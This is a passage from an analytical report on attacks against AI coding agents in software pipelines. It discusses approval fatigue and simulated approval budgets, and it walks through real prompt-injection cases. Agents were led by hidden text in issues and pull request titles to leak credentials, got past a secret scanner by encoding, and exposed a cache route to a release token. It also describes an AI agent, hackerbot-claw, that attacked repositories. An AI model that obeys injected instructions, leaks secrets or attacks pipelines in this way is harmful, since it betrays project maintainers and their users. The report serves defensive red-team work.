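In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most of the code their agents write and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear of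 more incidents and approve more, although the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code) were less likely to approve changes to pipeline configuration or requests to read secret files. This is consistent with *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which links 31 of 290 problem reports to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a prompt that names only a script allows any command in that script to run.

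In a pipeline, people mostly approve pull requests rather than single commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over that period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but the agents were also updated during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality, so reviewers may have been right to approve more.

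Asking people to write permission rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules written by that study's 113 participants blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that a person explicitly approved most of the overreach at runtime. From their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues conclude that a harness shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

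### Fatigue and approval budgets in simulation

An attacker who controls an agent can exploit fatigue by making it ask again and again. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated this with an agent that handles email, files and industrial settings. They assume that a reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

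where L is the average number of legitimate requests per task and k counts earlier requests and attack attempts. With L = 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at first and 36% after ten earlier ones.

An approval budget limits the damage by refusing all further requests once a task reaches a fixed number of them. The table shows simulated results for a model that always obeys the attacker, with human review as the only barrier.

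| Requests allowed per task | Tasks with a severe unauthorised action (simulated) | Legitimate tasks completed (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

When Aljumaily and colleagues removed fatigue from the simulation, severe actions still occurred in 92.6% of tasks, so fatigue isn't the main cause of the result in the last row. A small chance of a mistake on each request adds up over many requests. When software refused any action outside a fixed list for each task, the simulated rate of severe actions was zero, even without a reviewer. Some milder attacks still succeeded, such as false statements in a report that the agent was allowed to write. Also in simulation, human review after the agent had read untrusted text cut the overall attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%, with 0.57 requests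 per legitimate task.

The study also includes runs with two real models, both small versions of Qwen2.5. They requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of trials, and the fixed rules let through 1.3% and 7.7%. These low rates are partly due to the rules and the scoring using the same list of authorised actions. The runs included no human reviewer or approval budget.

Results from Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on the reviewer formula. The formula starts with a 90% catch rate, but the testers caught only 17% early in their sessions. The formula may also reduce the catch rate too steeply, since 50 earlier requests would cut it by 97%, compared with roughly 70% among the testers. A request budget could therefore perform much worse in practice than the table suggests, because a reviewer who misses most dangerous requests will often miss the first one. Ferrybook could reasonably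 set a budget of two requests per issue, but it should rely on fixed rules to keep the coding agent away from the publishing token.

### Scoring an approval test

A red team needs three scores because a project can improve any one of them by making another worse. The invented results below compare two ways of approving a Ferrybook release across 40 attack trials and 60 legitimate tasks containing 600 actions.

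| Score | Calculation | Approval covers release.yml | Approval covers every file the run reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised effects per trial | Effects outside the approval ÷ valid attack trials | 26 / 40 = 0.65 | 4 / 40 = 0.10 |
| Legitimate actions wrongly blocked | Blocked legitimate actions ÷ all legitimate actions | 3 / 600 = 0.5% | 9 / 600 = 1.5% |
| Approvals requested per task | Requests ÷ legitimate tasks | 30 / 60 = 0.5 | 72 / 60 = 1.2 |

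The first score counts effects because one bad release can both add a file and leak a token. If the 26 effects came from 16 trials, the attack success rate would be 40%. The team has to list the authorised effects before the test and compare them with what changed, since the text of an approved command may not show everything the command did.

Even a low rate of wrongful blocking matters when an agent takes many actions. In its older post, Anthropic reports that its automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' work. At that rate, a task with 200 harmless actions would have 0.8 wrongful blocks on average. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

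The number of requests per task also affects the first score, because reviewers catch less as they handle more requests. A team that shows a fresh reviewer only one dangerous request will probably get an unrealistically good result. The team should mix the dangerous request with as many ordinary ones as Ferrybook's maintainers receive, vary its position, and report catches early and late in the sequence separately.

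## Vulnerability disclosures and incidents in deployed pipelines

Evidence about attacks on deployed pipelines comes from three kinds of report. In a demonstration, a researcher shows that an attack works on a real product. In an attempted attack, somebody aims hostile text or code at a project they don't control, but nobody can show that it worked. In a confirmed compromise, the attacker gained something, such as a working token or an unauthorised release. News coverage often doesn't distinguish between these categories. The difference matters most at Cline, which makes the coding agent of the same name, because a demonstrated flaw and an unauthorised release came within weeks of each other there.

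### Demonstrations on real products

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed a group of attacks that he calls Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University as his collaborators. The attacks worked on three agents that run on GitHub, one each from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The attacker wrote instructions in a pull request or issue, and the agent responded by publishing stolen credentials on GitHub. Malware normally reports to a "command and control" server, but these attacks don't need one, so blocking connections to unknown servers wouldn't stop them.

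According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, Anthropic's security reviewer put the pull request's title into its prompt unfiltered. The agent then listed the model key and an access token as review findings in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot was better defended. GitHub had removed sensitive values from the environment of the agent's shell commands, added a scanner to catch outgoing secrets, and restricted network access. Guan got past all three controls. The values were still available in a parent process, a simple encoding hid them from the scanner, and the agent could send them out through an ordinary push to the repository. This attack required a person to assign the malicious issue to Copilot, whereas opening a pull request was enough to start Anthropic's agent.

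RoguePilot, which Orca Security disclosed in February 2026, also began with an issue. It targeted Codespaces, GitHub's service for editing a project on a cloud machine. According to The Hacker News, when a developer opened a codespace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. Instructions hidden in the description led Copilot to open a prepared pull request, read an internal file through it and send an access token to an outside server. The token gave control over the same repository, although a codespace isn't a pipeline runner.

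In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) showed how a repository with no malicious code can still compromise a developer who uses an agent such as Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a README with normal set-up steps and a package that deliberately fails on first use. The error message gives a command to run, which fetches the attacker's code from outside the repository, so reviewing every file in the repository would not reveal it.

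A person who followed the same set-up steps would have run the same code, so the 0DIN attack doesn't depend on an agent. But an agent makes the step easier to miss, because it fixes the error as a routine problem. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will actually execute. That would help with a script stored in the repository, but an attacker who controls the outside source could show harmless content first and change it before the command runs.

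| Product | Entry point | What the attacker could obtain | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Model key and GitHub token | Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, or critical |
| Gemini CLI Action | Fake instruction section in text on GitHub | Model key | Google paid $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue that someone assigns to it | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | GitHub called it a known architectural limitation, later reopened the report and paid $500 |
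| Copilot in Codespaces | Hidden text in an issue | GitHub token | Microsoft patched it |
| Claude Code (0DIN's test) | Set-up steps and a package's error message | Anything the developer's account can reach | None reported |

None of these disclosures describes a victim. The vendors' responses are also a poor guide to severity. Anthropic and GitHub faced much the same weakness, but Anthropic rated it critical, while GitHub first described it as a known limitation.

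### Hidden attacks on real projects

The 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub can only be called attempts, because the text of an issue doesn't show whether an agent obeyed it. In one attack from July 2026, the attacker opened an issue reporting that Google's Gemini CLI crashed on certain keys. In hidden text, the attacker addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role, named its shell tool and told it to store a disguised copy of the access token where a later step might publish it. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

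Some of these attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an attack worked, and several were aimed at companies that pay for reports of flaws. The accounts also weren't throwaways, since among the 35 attacks whose author still had an account, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted the attack. Nakibly and Babo count all of these as attacks because a testing service can receive a real secret, and the project can't tell whether the attacker is a researcher or a thief.

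When the researchers replayed the attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight, and none after the HTML comments were removed. This suggests that some of the attacks could have worked on a project using a weak model, but it isn't evidence that any did. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unedited, so an agent that reads old issues could still encounter them.

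The census also leaves out instructions in visible titles, which is how Guan attacked Anthropic's reviewer and how a stranger could have attacked Cline.

### The unauthorised Cline release

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow to its own repository that ran Anthropic's agent on every new issue. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the agent, which could run shell commands. Cline had turned on an option that Anthropic's documentation labels as risky. The workflow pasted each issue's title into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could give the agent instructions by writing them in the title.

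Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month and describes it in *Clinejection*. He tested the attack on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the test shows that the attack could work but not how often it would succeed.

The triage job's token could read the repository and edit issues, and the only secret the job held directly was the model key. But all workflows on the main branch share a GitHub cache, which stores packages and other files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Code running in the triage job could replace the cached files with altered ones for the nightly release job to load. The release job held tokens for publishing to npm and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.

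Cline used those tokens for nightly test releases, but they also worked for production releases. Cline told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval. Someone with a nightly token could skip that step by publishing straight to the registry, so the chain Khan describes uses a prompt injection to bypass approval.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. He tried three more times over the next five weeks, but the only reply was what looked like an automated message with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The management page Cline used to check its work didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens.

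The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. Khan forwarded the message, and on 11 February Cline told him it had revoked every old token.

On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed another program, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. It then compared its releases with its source code and workflow records and found no other unauthorised release. The editor extension, which has a far larger audience, was not involved.

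The two accounts agree on the main events, but they don't establish every link between the injection flaw and the release.

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue could make the triage agent run code | Khan reproduced it in a copy; Cline accepts it | Established |
| Code in the triage job could reach the release job | Both accounts explain the route through the cache | Established as possible |
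| Somebody altered Cline's cache | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that matches a known tool | Likely |
| That person got in through the triage agent | Khan calls it the most obvious path | Not established |
| The same access yielded the npm token | Anonymous email; no record of the theft | Not established |
| The token still worked after 9 February | Cline admits that it deleted the wrong one | Established |
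| Somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline's investigation | Established |

The evidence therefore doesn't establish that a prompt injection caused the Cline release. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done but doesn't identify an issue that did it. Khan writes only that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. The inference is still good, because the flaw exposed the token that somebody later used, and the cache showed signs of tampering two weeks before the release. Logs of the triage agent running an outsider's code would be much stronger evidence, but neither account includes them.

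It is also unclear whether one person altered the cache, sent the email and published the release. Khan's cache-poisoning tool was public, so several people could have used it.

The confirmed harm was that people who installed version 2.3.0 also received OpenClaw, a program they hadn't asked for. Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and rates the impact as low. That rating fits what happened, but whoever held the token could just as easily have changed Cline itself.

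Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with a method that ties each release to a particular workflow run and commit. When it revokes a credential, it now checks the credential itself instead of relying on a management page.

### Malicious packages that appeal to agents

The PromptMink campaign gets malicious packages into projects by making them look useful. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, reports that the security company ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months. He attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

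The campaign uses two layers of packages. A developer or agent chooses a bait package from the first layer, which offers working tools for cryptocurrency projects and contains no malicious code. The bait package depends on a long list of other packages, most of them popular and safe, and a few from the malicious second layer. When npm removed one malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and changed their bait package to depend on it. The bait package kept whatever reputation it had built up.

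Early versions of the malicious code searched for files likely to contain passwords and keys. Later ones also gave the attackers remote access to the machine and copied whole projects. The attackers eventually moved the code from readable scripts into compiled files, which are harder for scanners and language models to inspect.

On 28 February 2026, a commit that lists Claude Opus as co-author added a malicious package to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency automatically. Pezo concludes that the package gave the attackers access to users' wallets. The package's presence in the project is well documented, but he doesn't report a theft or name a victim, so the loss of money is only a possibility.

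The co-author line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who writes a commit can add one. Panther, another security company, found that a related campaign disguised its commits as the work of trusted developers. Nothing suggests that this happened in openpaw-graveyard, but even a genuine line shows only that Claude helped with the commit, not whether Claude or the developer chose the package.

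Pezo argues that the packages deceive agents more successfully than people. His evidence is two cases, openpaw-graveyard and a bot that posted about using the same bait package because the package had a function it needed. Those cases can't support the comparison without a count of the people who installed the packages. The packages' detailed, boastful documentation might well attract an agent, but good documentation also attracts people.

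The case exposes a gap in some of the dependency defences. Unlike react-codeshift, a name that a model made up, these packages existed, so an existence check would have passed them. If a Ferrybook maintainer had to approve each new package, they could inspect the bait package and find nothing wrong. They would need to review everything it installs, and do so again whenever that list changes. A minimum age rule would have delayed the replacement packages, but only if it covered indirect dependencies.

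### Attacks that needed no prompt injection

Some pipeline attacks resemble prompt injection but don't require a language model. In ordinary script injection, the shell runs untrusted text as code.

The two flaws need different repairs. Maintainers fix script injection by keeping outside text out of commands, and a better model or a warning in the prompt does nothing against it. Separating the flaws also changes the attack count. Nakibly and Babo removed 30 script injection payloads from their census, and including them would have raised the number of attacks from 43 to 73.

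In late February and early March 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw attacked a series of public repositories. Datadog, a monitoring company it targeted, says the agent was designed to attack GitHub pipelines, including those that use language models. But the successful attacks that InfoQ (2026) describes exploited older flaws, for example through a malicious branch name in a Microsoft project and a malicious file name in a Datadog project.

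Two of hackerbot-claw's attacks yielded working credentials. One targeted awesome-go, a list of Go programming resources, whose workflow ran code from outsiders' pull requests in a job with a powerful token. The attacker refined its code over 18 hours until it obtained a token that could push and merge changes. Ferrybook's review job uses the same trigger, pull_request_target, so it would have the same flaw if someone added a step to run the contributor's tests.

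The other attack was on Trivy, a security scanner, and did much more damage. Nineteen minutes after the malicious code ran, the attacker was pushing commits with a stolen token. They then deleted 178 releases and published a suspicious editor extension.

A far larger campaign in November 2026, which the security company Aikido named wfx-loot, began with credentials the attacker had already stolen. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that the attacker used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Malicious code then ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent out pipeline secrets and cloud credentials.

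The attacker in wfx-loot also forged passing test results to get around branch protection, the GitHub setting that blocks a merge until required checks pass. Ferrybook merges small changes automatically, so it would have to make sure that only its own test job can report a pass. Replacing stolen tokens wasn't always enough, because the attacker had changed some victims' cloud settings to be able to get back in.

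An agent gives outsiders a new way into a pipeline, but they can already get in through stolen tokens and careless workflow files, as these campaigns show. A project that secures only its agent remains open to those attacks.

### What a case report can establish

A case report can show that an entire attack chain works under real conditions. Benchmarks usually cover one or two steps, and even a live test in a fresh repository lacks the mistakes that accumulate in a real project. The Cline release was possible because an employee deleted the wrong token and a management page hid the error, a combination that no benchmark is likely to include.

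Readers can't calculate an attack success rate from case reports, because nobody counts the failed attempts or the unaffected pipelines. Suppose 1,000 projects install the same vulnerable agent, attackers try 200 of them, and four attacks succeed. The attack success rate is 2%, and 0.4% of all the projects are compromised. If only two of the four cases become public, readers see two successes and no failures, and can't calculate either figure.

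Figures from a large campaign can be a poor measure of how often an attack succeeds. In wfx-loot, the malicious code ran in about 3% of the repositories where the attacker opened a test pull request. The true number of successes may be higher, because the attacker usually deleted the records of a run within a minute. The test pull requests only checked whether a stolen token could write to the repository, so the remaining 97% are not all cases in which a defence worked.

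Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Khan could spot the suspicious failures at Cline only because its pipeline logs were public. Researchers also have more reason to test well-known products, especially those whose makers pay for vulnerability reports. Many disclosures about one product may therefore mean that it is insecure or that more people have examined it.

Most of the organisations that publish these cases sell security products. Pezo recommends ReversingLabs' own scanner as protection against PromptMink. Likhith (2026) puts the detection of the Cline release by his company, StepSecurity, in the headline of *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. StepSecurity's system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication, which is a useful result but also promotes its product. AIR, which disclosed Plugin4Shell, has a similar commercial interest.

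Companies that suffer an attack have reasons to make it look smaller. Datadog writes that the hackerbot-claw attack validated its existing defences, while InfoQ reports that Datadog deployed emergency fixes within nine hours. Both can be true, and Datadog adds that it strengthened its systems afterwards, but the first statement alone makes the attack look less serious. Cline wrongly said on 11 February that it had revoked every old token.

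Findings from companies with a commercial interest can still be true, and some of their claims are easy for others to check. Anyone with copies of two Cline releases can compare the files, and anyone can read a public commit. It is much harder to verify that a particular state-linked group wrote a package. Findings that run against the publisher's interest also deserve somewhat more trust. Nakibly and Babo conclude that hidden attacks on agents are rare, though their employer, the security company Radware, would gain more from a wave of attacks.

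Case reports are most useful to a red team when they suggest questions about its own pipeline. After reading about Cline, Ferrybook's team could check whether the triage job shares a cache with the release job. It could also test whether the registry still accepts a revoked publishing token. Neither check requires a language model or repeated runs.
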